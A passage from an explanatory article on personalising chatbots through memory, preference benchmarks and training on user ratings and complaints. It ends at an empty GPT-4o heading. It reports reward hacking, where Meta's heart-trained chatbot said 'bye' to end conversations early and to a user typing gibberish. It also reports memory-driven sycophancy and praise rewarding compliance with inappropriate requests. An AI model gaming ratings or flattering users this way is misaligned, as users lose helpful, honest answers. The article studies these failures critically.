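PrefEval leaves the whole conversation in the prompt, so it can't show whether a memory system would have saved the preference. Its preferences also don't change over time. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark that includes changing preferences. It has 20 invented people and about 6,000 questions, some of which test whether a chatbot uses someone's latest preference or an outdated one. Its successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has over 1,000 invented people and 26,000 preferences, most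 of which they reveal indirectly.

Preferences are harder for a chatbot to follow when the user doesn't state them outright, for example when someone deletes emojis instead of asking for none. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models did much worse as conversations got longer and people expressed their preferences less directly. The models also had difficulty applying a preference to a situation the user had never discussed.

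OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT is better at recalling facts about users than at following their preferences. Windows Report gives 2026 figures of 82.8% for recalling facts correctly and 71.3% for following preferences. The two tests may not be equally hard, so the comparison is rough.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could learn from comments on its earlier answers. The tasks came from 11 datasets, including legal, academic and creative writing. An AI model played the user and commented on the chatbot's answers to 80% of the tasks, and the chatbot then did the remaining 20% with those comments in its memory. Memory usually helped, but on tasks with a short prompt and a long answer, the chatbot did better with no memory than with any of the memory systems tested.

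None of the three specialised memory systems consistently beat the simple method of storing the feedback and searching it for relevant passages. Ai and colleagues think this is because the specialised systems treat everything as facts to recall. Feedback such as "your last summary buried the main point" is advice on how to do a task, unlike a fact such as "the user lives in Leeds". The specialised systems did beat one of the simple search methods on a dataset of questions about past conversations, the kind of test their designers had in mind.

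Simulated users are cheap, but they may not complain about the same things as real ones. *TellOnce* (2026), which tests whether correcting a coding agent once improves its later actions, compared its simulated user with five real researchers across 790 judgements. The simulated user spotted 95% of the occasions that called for a correction, but its feedback expressed the researcher's preference only 67% of the time. A system that learned perfectly from such feedback would still get some of the researchers' preferences wrong.

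### When each kind of document needs its own preference

People often correct a chatbot by editing its text instead of complaining. An edit shows what the user wanted in that document, but not why, or whether they would want the same elsewhere. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a test of this problem called PRELUDE. A simulated user wanted news articles retold as playful stories for young children, Wikipedia pages as bullet points and film reviews as questions and answers. The test used five such styles for summaries and four for emails. The writing assistant saw each document but was not told its category.

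The researchers counted how many tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace across 200 documents. They compared assistants that learned a single preference with one that kept a separate description for each document. After an edit, the latter used a language model to describe the preference behind the change and stored the description with a numerical representation of the document. For each new document, it found the five most similar earlier documents and combined their descriptions.

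| What the assistant learned | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, from the first few edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences from the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Nothing, but given the correct preference each time | 6,573 | 1,851 |

When the assistant learned a single preference for all documents, the user had to make 20% to 35% more edits to summaries than when it learned nothing, presumably because it was writing in the wrong style. For emails, a single preference helped a little, perhaps because the styles had more in common. Using preferences learned from similar documents cut edits by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails.

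Even so, the matching often failed. In the summary task, the assistant's description was closest to the correct style only 48% of the time, against 20% by chance. In a small test, three people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers gave them. They made no changes to 60% of this assistant's summaries, compared with 77% when the assistant was given the correct preference.

*PREDICT* (2024) criticises the choice of preferences in PRELUDE. Some, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway, and "short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five summary styles. An assistant that picked the wrong style could therefore still meet some of the user's preferences. Applying one person's corrections everywhere might do more damage if their preferences differed more between kinds of document.

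### A user's taste as a list of weights

Instead of storing a correction in words, a developer can store it as numbers. An ordinary reward model predicts one score for an answer, whoever is reading. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% unhappy every time. They propose a score that depends on the user:

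**r(user, prompt, answer) = w(user) · φ(prompt, answer)**

Here φ is a list of features of the answer, which the system learns from many people's ratings and which are the same for everyone. The list *w* sets how much one user cares about each feature. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add calculation as in the formula for Google's video recommender. The chance that the user prefers answer A to answer B is then

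**P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))**

For a new user, the system keeps φ fixed and learns only *w*, which can take just a few comparisons. The developer can then use the scores to choose among candidate answers without retraining the chatbot.

An invented example shows how this carries a preference to a new topic. Suppose there are only two features, brevity and chattiness, each scored from 0 to 1. In coding chats, a user makes three choices:

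- A short, plain answer (1, 0) over a long, plain one (0, 0), so the weight on brevity is positive.
- A long, plain answer (0, 0) over a long, chatty one (0, 1), so the weight on chattiness is negative.
- A short, chatty answer (1, 1) over a long, plain one (0, 0), so brevity matters more than chattiness.

The weights (2, −1) fit all three choices, though other pairs would too. The user now asks about travel and has never rated a travel answer. Answer A is fairly short and a little chatty (0.8, 0.4), and scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. Answer B is longer and plainer (0.2, 0.1), and scores 0.3. The difference is 0.9, so the model predicts a 71% chance that the user will prefer A. This is a good prediction if the user wants the same things from travel answers as from coding answers.

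Now the user asks about a medicine and wants detail. The model compares a short answer (0.9, 0) with a thorough one (0.1, 0) and predicts an 83% chance that the user will prefer the short one. If the user's real weight on brevity is −2 for medical questions, the true chance is 17%. Collecting more coding comparisons won't reveal the mistake. Pooling equal numbers of coding and medical comparisons could make things worse, because the two weights on brevity would roughly cancel out and the model would predict badly on both topics.

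Because φ depends on the prompt as well as the answer, the system could treat "brevity in a medical answer" as a separate feature with its own weight. But that feature is zero in every coding chat, so the coding comparisons can't be used to estimate its weight. The user would have to rate some medical answers too, or the system would have to guess from other people's preferences. Separate features for each setting keep a correction from applying where it doesn't belong, but they also limit useful transfer, so the choice of features largely determines how far a correction can spread.

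The system also needs ratings from many people to learn features that will suit a newcomer. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across all users. With *m* raters who each judge *n* pairs of answers, and *m* large, the limit for a given model is approximately

**√(2 ln(2/δ) × (V₁/n + V₂) ÷ m)**

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. V₁ measures how much the model's error varies between one person's judgements, and V₂ how much its average error varies between people. Asking the same raters for more judgements shrinks only the V₁ term, so even endless ratings from ten people leave some uncertainty about everyone else. Recruiting more raters shrinks both. In experiments with language models, the personalised scores helped more when there were more raters and they disagreed more.

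### Remembering too eagerly

A memory can also make a chatbot worse at handling unrelated requests. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested several memory systems for over-personalisation, which includes bringing up irrelevant memories, repeating them, and using them to flatter or agree with the user. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the system and the model.

On requests unrelated to any memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, since it had no memories to bring up. Its score fell to 77.6 when the software simply searched for similar past exchanges, and to 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system. More elaborate systems generally did worse, perhaps because a summary such as "loves hiking" seems relevant to more requests than a particular chat about boots. The average score on the sycophancy tests fell too, from 78 without memory to 36 with simple search. OpenAI has also found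 that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in ChatGPT.

People don't necessarily want the personalisation that developers build for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, and some of the answers used memories about them. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they liked heavy personalisation less. Automatic judges favoured the personalised answers more often than the users did, so a developer who relies on such judges may make a chatbot bring up memories too often.

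The researchers then trained a reward model on the participants' choices, using features that described the use of memory and general answer quality. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people who were not in its training data, and did better with both kinds of feature than with either alone. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) similarly argues that tests should examine both whether an assistant remembers a preference and whether it uses it at the right times.

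Users can roughly check how stored corrections affect answers by turning personalization off. Gemini's "Try without personalization" option regenerates an answer, and Claude lets users turn off memory for one chat before sending the first message. But these options exclude everything the assistant has stored about the user. To measure the effect of a single correction, a tester would have to delete only that note and compare the answers.

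## Training a language model on user ratings and complaints

Training a chatbot on user feedback changes the weights that all users share, so a user can't turn off the effect the way they can turn off the chatbot's memory. The developer collects ratings or searches old conversations for complaints, turns them into training examples, trains the model, and tests it on prompts that received no feedback.

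### From a complaint to a training example

Users rate few of a chatbot's answers, even when rating is easy. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022 and let visitors give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 2.8 million of the chatbot's messages in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* and found that users had rated fewer than one in 20.

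Complaints in the conversation itself are more common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations between people and various language models, and found feedback in 77 of them. They sorted the 101 cases into five kinds:

- The user repeats or rephrases the request (37 cases).
- The user asks for something the answer left out (24).
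- The user points out a mistake and explains how to fix it (18).
- The user points out a mistake without explaining (13).
- The user praises or thanks the chatbot (9).

A language model then searched for the same kinds of feedback. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched the 101 the human reader had found. Many of the others were debatable, such as a follow-up question that might or might not imply that the first answer was incomplete. This method extracted about 174,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations.

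Liu, Zhang and Choi set a harder test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used the same five kinds of feedback to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. It labelled 42% to 55% of messages correctly, depending on how finely it had to sort them, but only 22% to 31% with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' instructions. With the better instructions, it found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A developer who relies on such a detector will miss most complaints and train on some messages that weren't complaints.

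A complaint also rarely includes the answer the user wanted. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the missing answers for complaints in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In one conversation, a user asked how to structure and write a piece of literature, then asked for something more precise and less elementary. GPT-4 summarised this as a preference and wrote a new answer that followed it. The researchers made 20,281 training pairs this way, each with the new answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

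The training prompt stops before the complaint, so the model learns to give the corrected answer without waiting for a complaint. The correction can therefore transfer to other people, but it may not suit all of them. A schoolchild who asks the same question may need the original, elementary answer.

Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot to answer unsafe messages with a stock sentence suggesting a change of subject. The share of its answers that a reward model rated as good fell from 90% to 40%, probably because it had begun to use the sentence in harmless conversations too. Varying the sentence to mention the topic raised the share to 88%. Adding examples of harmless conversations in which the sentence would be wrong raised it to 90%, and the model still answered the most hostile messages safely over 99% of the time.

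### The mathematics of ratings and training

Let *x* be the prompt, including the conversation so far, *y* the model's answer, and *r(x, y)* the score that a reward model gives the answer. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)), converts any score into a probability.

For thumbs ratings, σ(*r(x, y)*) is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. Let *t* be 1 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 0 if they pressed thumbs-down. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the logistic loss, added up over all the ratings:

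**loss = −*t* log σ(*r(x, y)*) − (1 − *t*) log(1 − σ(*r(x, y)*))**

A reward model score of 2 predicts an 88% chance of a thumbs-up. The loss is 0.13 if the user presses thumbs-up and 2.13 if they press thumbs-down, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Sometimes people compare two answers to the same prompt instead. If they preferred *y₁* to *y₂*, the same formula that Barreto and colleagues apply to a single user, the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, gives the probability of that choice as

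**P(*y₁* over *y₂*) = σ(*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*)**

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore show which answer is better, but not whether either is any good.

The developer then uses the scores to change the language model. Let *π(y | x)* be the probability that the new model answers prompt *x* with *y*, and *π₀(y | x)* the same probability for the old model. RLHF looks for the new model that maximises

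**E[*r(x, y)*] − *β* E[log(*π(y | x)* ÷ *π₀(y | x)*)]**

where E means the average over the training prompts and the answers the new model writes to them. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the old model, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *β* sets its strength. A developer can also add other scores to the reward, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings in its GPT-4o update.

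If training worked perfectly, the new model would satisfy

***π(y | x)* = *π₀(y | x)* × exp(*r(x, y)* ÷ *β*) ÷ *Z(x)***

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old model gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20%, and the reward model scores the short one 1 point higher. With *β* = 1, the new model would give the short answer 40% of the time. With *β* = 0.2, it would do so 97% of the time. A weak penalty can turn users' mild preference for short answers into something the model does almost always.

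The penalty covers only the prompts used in training. If those prompts include no medical questions, nothing in the formula directly stops the model's answers to medical questions from changing as the shared weights change.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on comparisons. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss with an implicit reward:

***r(x, y)* = *β* log(*π(y | x)* ÷ *π₀(y | x)*)**

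An answer's implicit reward is high if training has made the model more likely to write it.

### Why the reward model does the generalising

During RLHF, the language model writes new answers that no user has rated, and the reward model predicts how users would have rated them. If those predictions are wrong for travel answers, the language model will learn to write the wrong kind of travel answer, even if the reward model fits every rating that users gave to coding answers.

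In the BlenderBot project, Xu and colleagues found that results depended on how they used the same logs to train the small version of the chatbot. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings raised the share of answers that their reward model classified as good from 83% to 85%, but lowered the answers' overlap with expert-written ones from 16.5 to 15.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the researchers trained a reward model on the thumbs ratings and used it to label the chatbot's unrated messages too, the figures rose to 90% and 16.8. Adding data from paid raters and safety data to the reward model's training brought the overlap to 17.5, and a second round of training brought it to 17.8. The overlap is the safer measure, because a reward model's scores are biased towards a chatbot trained to raise them.

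In the final comparison, people judged 94.4% of answers from the full-sized BlenderBot 3x good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, BlenderBot 3. This was one of the earlier demonstrations that a developer could improve a public chatbot by training it on users' reactions, though much of the benefit came from paying people to check those reactions.

The thumbs ratings were noisy. About 30% of the participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Paid raters judged as good 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained only on the thumbs ratings agreed with the paid raters on 80.7% of test messages. Dropping users whose ratings often contradicted a model trained on other ratings raised agreement to 82.0%. But training on the paid raters' labels raised it to 88.8%.

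More ratings don't help if they all leave the same question open. In an invented example, a chatbot answers questions about bicycle repair. Every answer that users liked was correct and had numbered steps, and every answer they disliked was wrong and had none. One reward model has learned to score correctness and another to score numbered steps:

| Answer | Users' rating | Correctness model | Numbered-steps model |
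|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with steps | Thumbs-up | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, without steps | Thumbs-down | −2 | −2 |
| Correct, without steps | Unrated | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong, with steps | Unrated | −2 | 2 |

The two models have the same loss, even after a million ratings like those in the first two rows. RLHF with the second model would teach the chatbot to put numbered steps in its answers whether or not the answers were correct. A few ratings of wrong answers with steps would distinguish the two models, so a developer should look for answers on which plausible reward models disagree and ask people to rate those.

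Don-Yehiya and colleagues used two leading reward models to compare language models before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

| Size of language model | Human judge | Eurus-RM-7b | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion weights | 69% | 31% | 48% |
| 2.8 billion weights | 81.5% | 38% | 60% |
| 7 billion weights | 77% | 70% | 72% |

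The two reward models roughly agreed with each other and with the human judge about the largest model's answers, but not about the smaller models' answers. The researchers suspect that both reward models had learned only from answers by stronger models. Checking only the largest model's answers would not have revealed the disagreement.

### Reward accuracy outside the training data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether a separate reward model is more accurate on unfamiliar material than DPO's implicit one. They trained both on one collection of preferences and counted how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score. The separate reward model did better in 52% of experiments on new examples from the same collection, and in over 90% on other collections. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by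 3% on average and by 7% in the worst case.

The separate model also did better when the researchers changed only the prompts, asking for summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts, and when they changed only the answers, using a different language model to write them. The change in answers matters for RLHF because the language model begins to give unfamiliar answers during training, even to familiar prompts.

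The difference in accuracy affected the finished chatbot. Lin and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on new answers ranked by one of the reward models. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap. On test examples from the data it had trained on, a DPO version of Mistral-7B picked the better answer 75.9% of the time, against 73.2% for a separate reward model. On related topics from an outside benchmark, the separate model averaged 74% and the DPO version 53%, barely above chance. The DPO version's accuracy ranged from 19% to 76% depending on the training data, so in some cases it usually preferred the worse answer. The researchers think a DPO model favours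 answers in its own style, regardless of quality. The two papers report gaps of different sizes, but in both, the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on familiar data and differed more on other data.

Data from paid workers may not prepare a system for messages from the public either. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, trained on standard datasets, scored 51 out of 100 at recognising unsafe messages from the live site. A version trained on some of the site's messages scored 98. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the original classifier had already filtered the site's messages, so the unsafe ones left were those it had missed.

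Transfer is easier when only the topic changes. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that people with different political views could accept. Their reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how far that person would agree with a statement. They grouped the questions into 110 topics and kept some topics out of training. Participants preferred the model's statements to other people's opinions 78% of the time on familiar topics and 76% on new ones. When each person's favourite statement was compared with their favourite opinion, the figures were 65% and 60%. But every question was about British public policy, and the task never changed. A developer training on complaints about coding answers could use the same design by leaving out whole subjects instead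 of a random tenth of the prompts.

More recently, *Learning through Discernment* trained a small model to judge from a user's reply whether an answer had satisfied them, with the aim of mistaking no more than 3% of negative replies for approval. The researcher then trained it nine more times, leaving out a different type of task each time. On the omitted type, the model mistook between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative replies for approval, and it did worst on booking and ordering. These figures measure agreement with the larger model that supplied the labels, which made mistakes of its own. In a later version, the larger model mistook about half of the polite complaints for approval.

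### Why studies of complaints disagree

Before training on user feedback, Liu, Zhang and Choi examined the requests that had led to it in two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were testing the models, requests that led to praise scored lower overall than random ones on a rubric covering qualities such as specificity and complexity. This was not the case in WildChat. In both collections, user messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. People often praised a chatbot for complying with an inappropriate request. A developer who rewards every praised answer may therefore teach the model to comply when it should refuse. Shi and colleagues tried to limit this risk by instructing GPT-4 to keep its rewritten answers safe.

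Liu, Zhang and Choi asked whether the content of a complaint is useful in addition to the fact that somebody complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw only the request, and in another it also saw the original answer and the complaint. For comparison, it also answered random requests. The researchers then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each type.

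They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people for the test, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores for models trained on WildChat:

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
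| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, without showing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints, showing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of the three training sets on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the same pattern, except that Mistral gained nothing from the complaints on MT-Bench.

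One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Their comparison of the training answers supports this. A reward model rated the answer that used the complaint as better in 44% of cases when given both the WildChat request and the complaint, but in only 9% when given the request alone. Many of the new answers suited the user who had complained but were worse answers to the original request. Training on them teaches the model to apply one user's later preference to anyone who makes a similar request.

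Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported clear gains, but they started with models that had never learned to chat, so almost any conversations would have helped. They fine-tuned the models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the results to the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. When they trained the largest model on random chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, against 78% with praised answers, so the praise itself added perhaps three points. When they also trained the model to avoid answers that users had criticised, the figure rose to 79%.

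Liu, Zhang and Choi used much the same method, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely without rewriting either. After this training, Vicuna, which was already a chat model, scored almost no higher on MT-Bench and 2 to 5 points lower on WildBench.

Training on WildFeedback improved even models that already followed instructions well. Phi 3's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Much of that improvement didn't depend on user feedback, since Phi 3 reached 32.5% after similar training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better answers. Across six such comparisons on AlpacaEval, with three models and two ways of generating the answers, WildFeedback's advantage over UltraFeedback ranged from −1.2 to 4.3 points. The datasets also contain different prompts, so user complaints may not explain all of the difference.

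Shi and colleagues also tested their models on requests from people who had supplied no training data. With GPT-4 as judge, LLAMA 3 trained on WildFeedback won 45.5% of comparisons with the version trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8%. When GPT-4 was shown what each user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This is good evidence that the corrections transferred to new users. But the researchers chose test requests with typical preferences, so the result provides little evidence about people with unusual ones.

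The training method is a more likely explanation for the studies' different results than the difficulty of the questions. Models trained on WildFeedback outscored those trained on UltraFeedback in all six comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical problems, by 0.3 to 6.9 points, so complaints don't always hurt performance on hard questions. Liu, Zhang and Choi trained their models only to imitate the new answers, while Shi and colleagues also trained theirs to prefer the new answer to a rejected one. When the smaller models wrote the answers, Shi and colleagues discarded pairs in which the preferred answer didn't fit the user's wishes. They also started with stronger models. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

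### Training repeatedly on live use

A developer who trains once on old logs may be correcting mistakes that the current model no longer makes. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot designed to keep improving after release through successive large batches of training, rather than through updates during conversations. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar cycle for today's models. The developer collects records of normal use, trains on them without needing access to the users' own systems, releases the improved model and collects records again.

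Some newer methods can learn from each reply without a reward model or a rewritten answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model finds each token of its own answer before and after it sees the user's next message. If *yᵢ* is the token, *y₍<ᵢ₎* the tokens before it and *o* the user's next message, the training signal is

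***Aᵢ* = log *π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎)* − log *π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)***

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The chatbot says "yes" but adds an explanation, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so the training signal for them is negative and training makes them rarer. If the user's next message is instead an unrelated arithmetic question, the signal is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

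The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback, and its scores rose on all five held-out benchmarks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 |
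| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The improvement in mathematics and coding was less reliable than the other improvements. The mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4 when training used randomly chosen conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Training the same model simply to imitate the logged answers, many of which had annoyed users, cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

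The logs discussed above were old and contained other models' answers. To test continuous training, Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, it won over 95%. When the user's taste flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence without losing the earlier ones. These results show that a correction can carry over to new prompts of the same kind. The researchers suggest that a request to make a work email more formal would make later work emails more formal, but they didn't test whether birthday messages would stay casual. They also warn that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model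 towards unsafe behaviour.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in two rounds on MemoryBench, a benchmark by Ai and colleagues. The first round used existing logs, and the second used a simulated user's comments on the updated model's own answers. Scores on a fixed set of test tasks rose after each round. This shows that a second update can add to the first, but not whether the gains would continue over many more rounds.

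*Learning through Discernment* ran for much longer and found that a method could appear to work in the first week and later fail. A small model did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained every night on the attempts that seemed successful. It was also tested, every morning at least at first, on 50 tasks that it never trained on. When the researcher selected attempts by their true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and in a year-long run it was still 61 at the end. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's comments, its score peaked at about 52 on the sixth day, returned to its starting level by day 14 and was 5 after a year.

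The shop's simulated users sometimes thanked the assistant after it had failed. With one version of the reaction reader, three of five models learned from one to three such messages each. After the first night, their scores fell to between 0 and 3, and they had mostly stopped buying anything. A stricter reader that ignored thanks for effort kept four of five models at 53 to 60 for two weeks. But it approved few attempts, and by day 60 its models were no better than those that judged themselves.

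In a separate customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed a booking or an order. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it chose for training, the assistant had failed but the customer had thanked it.

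## Catching feedback that changes more than it should

A customer who thanks an assistant for a booking it never made is judging its manner, because the customer can't see whether the booking was made. Many chatbot ratings have this flaw to some degree, so training a shared model to get more positive ratings can easily change its behaviour more than it should. Meta reported this with heart reactions and OpenAI with thumbs ratings, both in live products in 2025.

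### Training on hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were associated with continued use. When the share of answers that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This doesn't show that the answers brought people back, since someone who already enjoys chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often.

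Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because a million examples from ordinary traffic would have included only about 1,000 with hearts. On later conversations, the model scored an answer with a heart above one without in 85% of random pairings. They also used the model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on real users.

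Next, they trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B. All three versions used the same reward models for helpfulness as judged by experts (with a weight of 0.7) and for safety (0.3). A third reward model predicted hearts, and its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

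| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even the 28% increase adds only about 280 per million answers. The 9.7% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many must have come from the same people.

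Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, where only the difference between two scores matters. If the scores are on the model's original scale, the larger drop, 0.25, means an expert would prefer the original chatbot's answer roughly 56% of the time, and the smaller drop means they would prefer it 52% of the time.

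### How the chatbot learned to say "bye"

The farewells in the last row of the table came from a pattern in the training data. Like the thumbs-up ratings in *CharacterFlywheel*, hearts often come at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were therefore about twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

The reward model learned to score farewells highly. It could not distinguish a goodbye that had pleased the user from one that merely appeared when a pleased user was leaving. If one of the chatbot's four answers to a prompt was a farewell, that answer was more likely to score highest, so training made farewells more common. The chatbot then began ending conversations before people had finished. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the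 highest weight on hearts said "bye" turn after turn to someone typing gibberish.

This is reward hacking, raising a score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from the version with a weight of 0.1 and list it as free of visible reward hacking. But its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Someone checking a sample of transcripts for absurd behaviour could easily have missed these changes.

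The farewells can't explain much of the 28% increase. If answers with farewells earn hearts at twice the usual rate, adding farewells to two more answers out of 100 would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. A more cheerful tone probably contributed more. The researchers found that the heart-trained versions sounded more positive and used more exclamation marks.

Shorter conversations may also have raised the rate, because it is measured in hearts per answer. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and conversations average ten answers. That is one heart per 1,000 answers. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight answers, the rate rises 25%, to one per 800, although no more people are pleased. Measuring hearts per user as well would show this.

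### Predicting a rating without measuring quality

The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which were also among the uses where hearts had been common in the training data. The reward model had learned what people like in a companion, but it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering such refusals out of the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

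A reward model trained on ratings can fail because it predicts the ratings badly, or because the ratings are a bad measure of quality. The correlation of 0.95 is evidence only against the first kind of failure. In Meta's experiment, users sent more hearts, as predicted, but the chatbot became less helpful, a problem that more accurate predictions of hearts would not have solved.

A correlation among ordinary chatbots also doesn't guarantee that the score will remain a good guide once a developer trains on it. Meta hadn't trained any of the ten earlier versions directly to earn hearts, and the friendlier ones may also have been better, so hearts could have tracked quality fairly well. But training on hearts rewards anything that raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with quality. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to screen new versions only alongside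 separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

### The GPT-4o update

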